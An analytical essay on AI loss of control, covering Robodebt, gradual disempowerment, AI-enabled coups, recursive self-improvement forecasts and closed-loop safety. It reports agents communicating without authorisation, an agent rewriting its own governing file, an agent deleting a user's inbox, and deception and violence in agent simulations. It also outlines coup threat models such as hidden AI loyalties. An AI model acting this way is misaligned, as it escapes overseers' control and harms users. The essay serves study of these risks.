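Robodebt shows that a right to appeal to a human may not be enough to stop a faulty automated scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled against averaging in numerous first-level cases while the scheme carried on. Each ruling helped the person who appealed but did little for everyone else. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that officials bring important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior staff and that the tribunal's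 successor publish significant first-level decisions on welfare. It also recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, and that it let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind them.

Robodebt is weaker evidence that AI could take control away from people who want to keep it. Ministers and officials chose to average people's incomes, and the inquiry found dishonesty and collusion to hide that this had no legal basis. A modern AI system might have prevented some of the harm, since it can read payslips and might have pointed out the conflict with the law. But critics could explain Robodebt's mistake in a sentence because it involved only simple division. A system that gave each person a different, plausible reason for their debt could have been much harder to expose.

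### A few people who no longer need staff

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone in particular taking power, but AI could also let a company or a small group take much more of it. Stix and colleagues, who also describe the scheming system inside an AI company, present this as a second scenario, which doesn't require any AI system to escape its owner's control.

In their account, a company uses its most advanced AI only internally and has it improve AI software. Outsiders can often tell that a company is expanding from the computer chips it buys and the electricity it uses, but better software needn't affect either. The company might therefore move far ahead before a regulator knew there was anything to investigate. With AI workers it could copy and run day and night, it could then outcompete businesses in almost any industry it entered.

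The usual limits on a company's power might fail in this scenario. Regulators could take months to investigate decisions the company's systems made in minutes. Employees would have little bargaining power if the company barely needed them, and the AI systems doing most of the work wouldn't strike. A government might also come to depend on the company for cyber defence or intelligence analysis, which would give the company political power even if nobody there had planned it.

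Stix and colleagues also describe a deliberate version, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers begin to use their unrestricted access to a new system for their own ends. They draw on 2025 work by Davidson, Finnveden and colleagues on how AI could make coups easier. A small group might give AI systems hidden loyalties, hack and take over automated military systems, develop weapons secretly, or paralyse the response before opponents could organise. A traditional coup requires many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn others.

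If a plan needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people to 10, that chance rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%.

Robodebt suggests that real staff provide less protection than this, because their decisions aren't independent. Some lawyers raised concerns, but the inquiry found that public servants went to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings. Human involvement did make it easier to find out afterwards what had happened, because the inquiry could question 115 witnesses, some of whom could describe discussions that a log of an AI system's actions would not contain.

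The hidden-progress scenario remains hypothetical, though a 2026 incident gives some support to its claim that outsiders would learn of problems late. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, it emerged that they had been communicating with one another without authorisation. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, the communication was visible inside OpenAI from May, but the company didn't understand its significance until a security alert in July. Independent investigators became involved only after OpenAI had found the problem, and OpenAI chose the period they examined and supplied much of their data.

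OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, so it was not hiding its progress to gain power. But if a company's own staff can misunderstand for two months what its agents are doing, a small group that did try to rule through AI might also lose control of it. That would not help everyone else, because the group would already have removed the people who could have intervened.

### Would people resist?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) criticised gradual scenarios as "insufficiently sociologically specified" because they describe in detail how AI would spread but include little about how people would respond. The scenarios include feedback that strengthens the trend but none that works against it, the way a thermostat works against the cold.

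Jedlička argues that people have seldom accepted disruptive technology passively. English textile workers known as Luddites destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly around the world, because countries have different laws and institutions.

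People may react before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a response strong enough to change how companies develop it or governments regulate it. Predicting that people will lose control could then help prevent that from happening.

The criticism identifies a real gap. Kulveit and colleagues explain parts of the mechanism, such as the loss of tax revenue and the replacement of police who might refuse orders, and they say that people can still intervene. But they don't explain when resistance would start or what would determine whether it worked, and neither does Jedlička. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen those already in power, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before sudden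 unrest interrupted them.

AI could weaken forms of resistance that depend on the human participation it replaces. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. A mass protest may succeed partly because police officers are reluctant to attack the crowd. If AI weakens both forms of resistance, people will have more power to resist early in the shift to automation than later. Courts and elections are different because people's votes and legal rights don't formally depend on how useful they are to the economy.

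### Can courts, elections and budgets reverse it?

Robodebt is somewhat reassuring because many of its victims had little money or economic leverage but still had legal rights. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the class action then helped people recover their money. The public inquiry was a key election commitment of the government that established it, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. SBS reports that a later investigation found 12 public servants, including two former department heads, had breached their code of conduct.

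So people can reverse automated decisions even after several watchdogs have failed. But all the institutions that corrected Robodebt relied on people who could understand the scheme without its help. Kulveit and colleagues expect this independence to weaken. If ministers, judges and auditors all depend on AI to explain what a government system is doing, they may keep their formal powers but become less able to recognise errors. Using AI wouldn't by itself make a court this dependent. A judge who can compare an AI summary with the original documents, or ask an independent expert, is much better able to spot a mistake than one who has only the summary.

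A legislature can also refuse to pay for a system it no longer trusts, but whether this is practical depends on how much staff the agency has kept to do the work without it. Suppose the imaginary benefits agency, which makes 1.2 million decisions a year, once employed 1,000 caseworkers and now has 100. A court orders it to stop using AI, and it can train 300 new caseworkers a year, who start work the year after. In the first year it completes only 120,000 decisions. By the time it has 1,000 caseworkers again, at the start of the fourth year, it has a backlog of more than 2.1 million decisions.

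Because of that delay, a court might let the faulty system keep running while the agency repaired it, and a minister might prefer a cheap fix to a full return to human decisions. Either choice could be sensible, because claimants need their money and the AI may get 99% of cases right. The agency would have more freedom to choose if it had kept 400 caseworkers, because it could then return to full strength in two years with a backlog of just over a million. But it would have had to pay the extra 300 throughout the years when the system seemed to be working well, and their salaries are part of what automation was supposed to save.

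## When could the development loop close?

The imaginary benefits agency needed three years to rebuild its staff after a court ordered it to stop using AI. Whether people would have that long to regain control of AI development depends on when AI systems could do all the work of AI research and on whether progress would then keep getting faster, two questions that are easy to confuse.

Good's 1965 argument went straight from automated research to self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. It defines research as automatable when AI can improve the technology at least as well as human researchers for the same cost, though companies might still employ people because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. It defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if it would continue even without more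 researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Progress at a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if the difficulty of making discoveries grew faster than its AI improved. There is also evidence that progress has already sped up at one laboratory that people still run.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" often hides this distinction. According to a 2026 note for METR, some people use it for any feedback from AI into better AI, while others reserve it for fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth. Two experts may therefore agree about the facts but disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

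### How the gains add up

Suppose AI improves in rounds, and the first round adds 10 points of capability on some scale. If each round yields half the gain of the last, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. However many rounds there are, the total never passes 20, twice the first gain. More generally, if each round yields r times the gain of the last and r is below 1, the total approaches

first gain / (1 − r)

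With r at 0.9, the tenth round adds about 4 points and the total can never exceed 100. With r at 1.1, the tenth round adds about 24, and each later round adds more. A small difference in r decides whether progress levels off or accelerates, and nobody can measure r precisely. AI helps to build better AI in both cases, so knowing that it helps doesn't tell us which case we are in.

The time each round takes also matters. If every round adds 10 points, and the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, then infinitely many rounds fit into two years and the curve on a graph approaches a vertical line. If a round can never take less than a month, because a training run has to finish, the curve can still become very steep but never approaches a vertical line. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research group Forethought,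 describes the time per round as pivotal but neglected. It argues that growth towards a vertical line is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, but that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming vertical.

Cunningham and colleagues replace the rounds with percentages and multiply three quantities. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

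The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets this at 1. It measures the effect of algorithms on AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to that score, or 6.5 in the units of the formula. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must then raise research effort by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

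The paper's rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, their productivity has grown by about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, and even that gain would leave the loop short of the threshold.

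An average over 16 points could hide a recent change, though. If AI had given researchers no help during the first eight points, the whole fourfold gain would have come in the last eight, at about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. That assumption is extreme, but the paper concludes that the effect has been growing and doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The economists' result requires a much smaller increase, from 9% to 15%, but much of the difference could come from how much AI actually helps researchers. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If the true figure at Anthropic were 1.5 instead of 4, the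 economists' formula would require a loop about six times stronger, within Naam's range. Naam still expects very rapid progress and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### When part of the work stays slow

Amdahl's law, which Anthropic uses to explain its code-review bottleneck, gives a simple limit on partial automation. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

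overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90 days' worth of a 100-day research project ten times faster, that part takes 9 days. The other 10 days are unchanged, so the whole project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it could never run more than ten times faster.

People's share of the time has risen from 10% to 53%, even though they work the same way as before. As AI speeds up everything else, people seem to delay the project more, and the commercial case for automating their work grows stronger. If that work is judging whether results are sound, a company trying to cut the largest remaining delay could remove its most important check.

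Some limits on progress would remain even if no people were involved in development. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where AI can improve one of the algorithms a model depends on but not another. Progress then comes in a spurt and stalls. It also stalls if an algorithm is already close to the best it can be. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

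Computing power may be the most important limit. Automated researchers would still need chips to run their experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Some advances may also be useful only in very large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If automated researchers discovered better algorithms while the supply of chips stayed the same, part of the benefit might not appear until larger training runs were possible.

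More capable AI can also bring in money for more chips, through revenue or investment. This feedback is slower because data centres take time to build. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States were cancelled because of local opposition. There is little direct evidence on how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from past changes in prices, but their results were inconclusive.

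Data could be another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that the loop can start most easily in coding and mathematics, because AI can generate many problems, check the answers automatically and train on those that pass. Checking is much harder where the only test is what happens in the real world. For this reason, *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce an AI that is superhuman in every field. At CSET's workshop, some participants thought it self-evident that an AI capable of doing AI research would succeed at most other things, while others expected costly data collection and slow trial and error in each new field.

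Research judgement is harder to classify, because it could be a lasting limit or just the next skill that AI acquires. Agents do well when someone has fixed the measure of success, but poorly when they must decide what counts as an answer. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if this never changed, because each researcher could steer far more work. It adds that AI used to fail at other qualitative skills, such as explaining why a joke is funny, and later became good at them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to acquire research judgement too, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly improved, where persistence uncovers many results that people had overlooked. The comparison is weaker where experiments are expensive, because a mathematician can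 check a proof without training a new model.

### Is progress already speeding up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability. It fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted results held back from the fitting. But the acceleration came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed that technique, so AI progress can speed up for reasons other than the feedback loop.

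In September, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before, according to thezvi. Its later report on Haiku 5.5 put the figure at 1.7. In November, METR estimated about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure was higher than the Haiku figure because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

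METR calculated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes this result.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in ordinary work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

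METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, the pace without AI's help would be 1.2. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional by an author who works at OpenAI, reports that some sceptics replied that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on computing that is growing even faster. Both claims could be true, since more computing can explain why models improve without explaining why they began to improve faster. METR's statement covers only the computing used for training. Companies also use more and more computing to run AI agents that do research, and OpenAI reported in July that coding agents' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months.

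Anthropic's staff estimated a much larger benefit. In informal polls on Slack, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, Amdahl's law would explain why the company hadn't sped up twelvefold. If they were 12 times faster at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, the work overall would go only about twice as fast.

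A self-sustaining loop would keep raising the pace of development without more chips or staff. A doubled pace doesn't demonstrate this, because Anthropic has been adding computing power throughout, and another two years' worth of progress in the following year would only maintain the new pace. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it has no confidence in this conclusion. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply from the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much. He summarized METR's conclusion as being that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could accelerate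 further by default.

These results have made some of the previous year's scepticism outdated. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential 2025 experiment in which AI made experienced programmers slower, but the experiment tested tools from early that year. Ryan Greenblatt, a participant in CSET's workshop, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Naam argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster progress. That was a reasonable interpretation of the public models, which had improved at a steady pace apart from one jump with Mythos Preview, but METR's data on unreleased models made the claim much harder to defend in Anthropic's case.

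Naam's argument about diminishing returns has held up better. Noahpinion reports a similar argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress required more research spending than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. METR's result is consistent with this, because a company that increases its spending fast enough can speed up for years even as each improvement becomes more expensive.

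Companies can also make the opposite mistake of watching only for full automation. METR (2026) criticised the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before taking it over. By the autumn, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already met it.

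### Three futures

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls. This could happen because returns to larger models diminish, good research judgement needs a new kind of model, or the world runs short of chips or electricity. Anthropic thinks this future is unlikely because no capability it can measure has yet begun to level off. If it did happen, governments would have more time to adapt than in the other two.

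In the second scenario, AI does most of the development work while people still choose the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic believes the industry is probably heading toward this scenario, and METR's evidence that people work faster with AI assistance is consistent with that. The loop stays open, but each person directs so much work that the oversight problems of code review could spread to all of research.

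In the third scenario, full recursive self-improvement, the pace depends on the available computing power and how quickly AI systems find more efficient algorithms. People mainly oversee and verify the work of an expanding "virtual lab". Anthropic expects that such systems could transform other sciences too, though faster research can't make an election happen sooner or shorten the decades it takes to observe a drug's long-term effects.

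Experts disagree about which of these to expect, and more evidence may not resolve the disagreement soon. CSET found two main groups at its July 2025 workshop. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with people still ahead in some important areas. Both could explain away results that didn't fit their views. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, one person could see a sign of limited intelligence and another a software problem that engineers would soon fix. When AI automated more research tasks, one person could see growing momentum, while another could think AI had automated only the tasks that were easiest to specify.

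Some participants disagreed about what people would do after AI automated their current work. CSET describes an "expanding pie", in which automating one kind of work reveals another that only people can do, so researchers stay central however fast progress becomes. At first, this would look much like the approach to full automation, because AI would take over task after task in both cases. The two would differ in whether people kept finding new work that only they could do.

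CSET suggests tracking how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and finally to strategy. Workshop participants knew of no benchmarks for the last two stages. Because AI may move through the last stages quickly, strong evidence that it can do all of this work might appear only shortly before it does.

### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts for the next few years are less alike than they look because they concern different events. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made one of the most specific in *Automating AI Research* (2026). According to Cunningham and colleagues, he gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. In September 2026 he joined more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, in a paper on what would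 happen if automated research triggered an intelligence explosion. They expected AI to be able to automate months-long research projects within the next few years, according to *מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים*, an article on the Israeli news site Srugim.

| Source | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI does tasks that take a person about 100 hours | By the end of 2026, as a reasonable expectation |
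| Anthropic | AI does tasks that take a person weeks | In 2027, if the trend holds |
| OpenAI | The company builds a "true automated AI researcher" | By March 2028, as a goal |
| Clark | An AI system could build its own successor | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others | AI fully automates research projects that take people months | Within the next few years |
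| METR's 2025 panel | Effective compute grows three times as fast | By 2029: 20% chance (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |

Effective compute, in the last row, combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The panel consisted of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). It answered in August 2025, before the acceleration that METR later found. METR's doubling concerns benchmark scores, so it can't be compared directly with the panel's tripling, but it gives some reason to doubt the panel's low probabilities.

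Only Clark's forecast describes a system that could close the loop. OpenAI could reach its goal with an AI researcher that works on problems people choose, and a system that can finish a three-month project can't necessarily choose the next one. But Clark's forecast is about what AI could do, so it could come true while a company kept people in charge of every release. The sources also aren't independent, since Clark co-wrote Anthropic's essay. Anthropic and OpenAI both have commercial reasons to present automated research as close, though they also have much better information than outsiders.

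In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforces of the leading AI companies would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, mostly through AI. By August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. So far the forecast has been more accurate about numbers than about ability, because an agent is not equivalent to a researcher.

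Predictions of what would follow full automation vary much more. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that progress could become 2 to 20 times faster. Tom Davidson of Forethought considered a thousandfold leap in capabilities possible within a year. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, AI becomes able to transform the world less than a year after it automates its own improvement. thezvi considers METR's result several months ahead of that scenario's schedule. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts agreed that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, though many sceptics would also agree that it could.

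Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, has come to doubt that the debate should centre on an intelligence explosion. In his introduction to Naam's article, he was undecided about whether one would happen, but he expected AI to be strongly superhuman in most respects before long even without one. Steady growth that is too fast to follow might cause many of the same problems for people trying to supervise these systems.

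Many of the near-term forecasts depend on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Length here means how long a task takes a person, and a task counts if AI succeeds at it half the time. By this measure, Clark traces an increase from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. Anthropic says the length has recently doubled about every four months. If that continued, AI would reach a month of full-time work (160 hours) around the middle of 2027 and a year of work (2,000 hours) in the second half of 2028. With the earlier doubling time of seven months, it would not reach a year of work until the middle of 2030. Reaching a year of work would not be enough to close the loop, because half of the attempts would still fail and most of the tasks measured have a clear test of success. The trend is also becoming difficult to check. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview had already reached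 at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

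## Is a closed loop dangerous in itself?

A thermostat is a harmless closed loop. But in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Worley argued that closed-loop AI is more likely than open-loop AI to threaten humanity's existence, because it can improve before a person has judged whether it should. He compared it to a nuclear "dead hand", a device that launches missiles automatically after an attack and is potentially much more dangerous than a system in which a person must make the final decision.

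The comparison supports only part of Worley's claim. A dead hand fires once and doesn't learn from the result or adjust its aim, so by his own definition it is close to an open-loop system. It is frightening because nobody makes the decision and nobody can undo it, and both can be true with or without feedback.

### The moratorium and its problems

Any AI policy Worley designed would include a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. He guessed that this "perhaps makes us 20% safer", but didn't explain the figure. If he meant that it would remove a fifth of the risk, a 10% chance of catastrophe would fall to 8%. A commenter objected that the proposal makes AI safer by crippling what it can do. Worley replied that most AI safety policies do the same, and that he was offering only a marginal gain.

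He conceded five problems. Three of them make it hard to say which systems the moratorium covers. No system is perfectly open-loop, two open-loop systems can combine into a closed one, and a system can look open at one level but be closed at another. For example, a language model whose weights never change might still change its behaviour by keeping notes. The fourth problem is enforcement, because a closed-loop system could pass for an open-loop one until it was too capable to control. The fifth is that people will keep improving open-loop systems, which could become dangerous even with a human always in the loop.

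Read literally, the moratorium would ban a driverless delivery cart in a warehouse but allow a company to train increasingly capable models as long as an engineer approved each training run, even without reading the plans.

### Factories have run closed loops since the 1990s

Jordan Reynolds, whose definition of a closed loop requires an evaluation, offered a counterexample to Worley, saying that most advanced process manufacturing uses closed-loop AI. The usual method is model predictive control. The controller predicts how a process would respond to various settings, chooses the best plan, carries out the first step, measures the result and plans again. Some of these controllers have used neural networks since the mid-1990s. Self-driving cars, unmanned aircraft and some heating systems also run closed loops.

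Engineers keep such systems safe by limiting how far and how fast the systems can change anything. Suppose a controller can set a reactor's heater between 40% and 60% of full power, and can move it by at most one percentage point a minute. If the heater is at 50% and a broken sensor reports that the reactor is freezing, the controller can only raise it to 60%, and the rise takes ten minutes, which gives an operator time to notice. The engineers only needed to know that the reactor can survive at 60%, not to foresee the broken sensor.

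Reynolds gave no accident figures, so his comment doesn't show how safe these loops are. But if they are as common as he says, it is hard to argue that a feedback loop is seriously dangerous just because no person is in it. He suggested that anyone writing rules about humans in the loop should start with how control engineers have already solved the problem.

### What a factory controller can't do

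The engineers' solution depends on knowing everything the controller can affect. A heater has one dial, but an agent with a command line and internet access has nothing comparable, because one command might correct a typo or delete a customer database. Limiting the agent to ten commands a minute would slow it down but wouldn't reduce the damage a single command could do.

In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) analyse an extreme kind of generality that they call open-ended AI. An open-ended system keeps producing outputs that are novel and learnable. They are novel if an observer who stopped learning today would always find some later outputs harder to predict than earlier ones, and learnable if an observer who has seen more of the system's history predicts them better. A safety test of such a system can therefore go out of date. The harm that an observer expects today from an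 output next month might be acceptable while the harm expected from one next year is not, so passing a test on the first is little evidence that the second is safe.

Novelty doesn't have to be harmful. A program that composed ever stranger music could meet the definition without hurting anyone. Learnability is mildly reassuring, since it means watching the system helps, provided the observer can keep up. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems aren't yet in wide use, but argue that agents with lasting memories already share some of their properties.

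A factory controller also can't raise its own upper limit. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to the file that governed its behaviour. Nobody noticed the resulting change for two weeks. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent had been told to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

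In both cases the limit was text that the agent could edit or lose. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such instructions from gates in the surrounding software, which block an action whatever the model concludes. The heater's 60% limit is a gate. Gates are much more dependable, but only if the agent can't rewrite them, and agents now write much of the software at AI companies.

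The third difference is that a reactor controller has few ways to influence its thermometer except by heating the reactor, while an agent may be able to change the test it has to pass, even without cheating. Another commenter under *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* imagined a chatbot that learns continuously by checking its answers against trusted sources and training only on text that agrees with the facts it has confirmed. If it once confirmed something false, it would reject every text that contradicted the mistake and grow more confident, while improving by its own measure.

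### Does a dangerous system need aims of its own?

Some people doubt that a closed loop is dangerous in itself because they think AI systems have no aims of their own. If they are right, a loop without people would keep doing what people had set it to do.

In an Apollo Research report on loss of control, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which they expect to happen occasionally even if researchers solve misalignment.

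Researchers can also study a model's aims without settling what goes on inside it. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a misaligned motive by behaviour, as the pursuit of objectives that diverge from what people intended. They scored 13 models on motive, harmful capability and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so a model's combined score is low if any one of them is close to zero. The combined scores correlated strongly (0.84) with how often the models failed in contained simulations of loss of control.

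Some of that agreement is probably built in, because Huang and colleagues constructed the simulations from the same kinds of behaviour they had scored. Multiplying the scores also works better for a scheming system than for a faulty one, since a benefits system that misreads payslips would score zero for motive and therefore zero overall. Still, the objection has some force, because ordinary errors are easier to catch than ones a scheming system has hidden.

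### Will organisations choose to keep control?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, which allows for enormous effects. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. According to Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society gradually. They regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

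Everyone worried about self-governing AI would agree with the prescription, but there is a dispute about whether organisations that can keep control will go on paying for it. That depends heavily on who pays for the damage when something fails. Suppose a human reviewer costs a company $2 million a year, and removing her adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an accident that does $500 million of damage. The added expected damage is $5 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would keep her. If the company had to pay for only a fifth of the damage, and its customers and neighbours paid for the rest, its own expected loss would be $1 million a year and it would save money by removing her.

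Companies' actions so far don't clearly support either side. The software company that He and colleagues studied let human review decline, but it added AI reviewers. Anthropic replaced many of Claude Code's permission requests with a classifier, while people kept control of the sandbox. OpenAI has paused training after incidents. Organisations seem to keep choosing some form of control, though often a cheaper one that needs fewer people.

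Other critics dispute the pace. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six claims in the essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to AI progress, and that control is enough without alignment. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies. Slow change would help people notice and respond to problems, but it wouldn't rule out losing control, because the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is itself gradual.

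Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets one interview with Narayanan as describing a near future in which chief executives could leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. The post is by a critic and may exaggerate. If its reading is fair, a future that Narayanan would call normal could include much of the handover described here, with a person still formally in charge.

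### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Anthropic warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. It also sells AI, and telling the public that a product may soon build its own successor implies that the product is very good. Strict rules could also be easier for a large company to follow than for a small rival.

This is a good reason to discount claims that rest only on a company's word, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research AI leads, but not to dismiss the concern itself. Wiener raised that concern in 1960, when there was no AI industry to promote. Companies also have reasons to play down the danger, since a product its maker can't supervise may put off customers and regulators.

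People who agree that a technology is hard to control can still disagree about whether to build it more slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* takes the danger seriously and concludes that the United States must not slow its defensive work while its adversaries speed up their offensive work. A company can also sincerely believe its own warning and use it to argue for going faster.

### Groups of agents that set their own rules

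Several research teams have tested what AI agents do when they can make rules for one another. *Project Sid* (2024), an early example from the company Altera, put agents in the video game Minecraft under a constitution that required them to pay about 20% of their possessions in tax. The society had 25 ordinary agents, three "influencers" who campaigned for or against taxes, and an election manager. Each simulation lasted 20 minutes, with a vote on amendments halfway through.

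The agents mostly paid what the law required. In one run, after influencers campaigned against taxes, voters cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and the average payment fell to 9%. When the researchers blocked any change to the constitution, payments stayed the same. The agents could vote to change the laws, but the researchers had written the first ones, designed the election and planted the campaigners. The researchers also acknowledged that models trained on human writing can't show how a society would invent democracy from nothing.

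*Emergence World* gave the agents more time and more freedom. Akkil and colleagues ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. Agents could propose laws at a town hall, and a law needed the support of 70% of those voting. Agents could die if they ran out of energy. Every town began with the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception.

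| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution | Violence, theft and arson | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | Rose throughout | 5 |
| Mixture | 3 | 15 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | Rose quickly until every agent had died, within four days | 4 |
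| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | Little | 0 |

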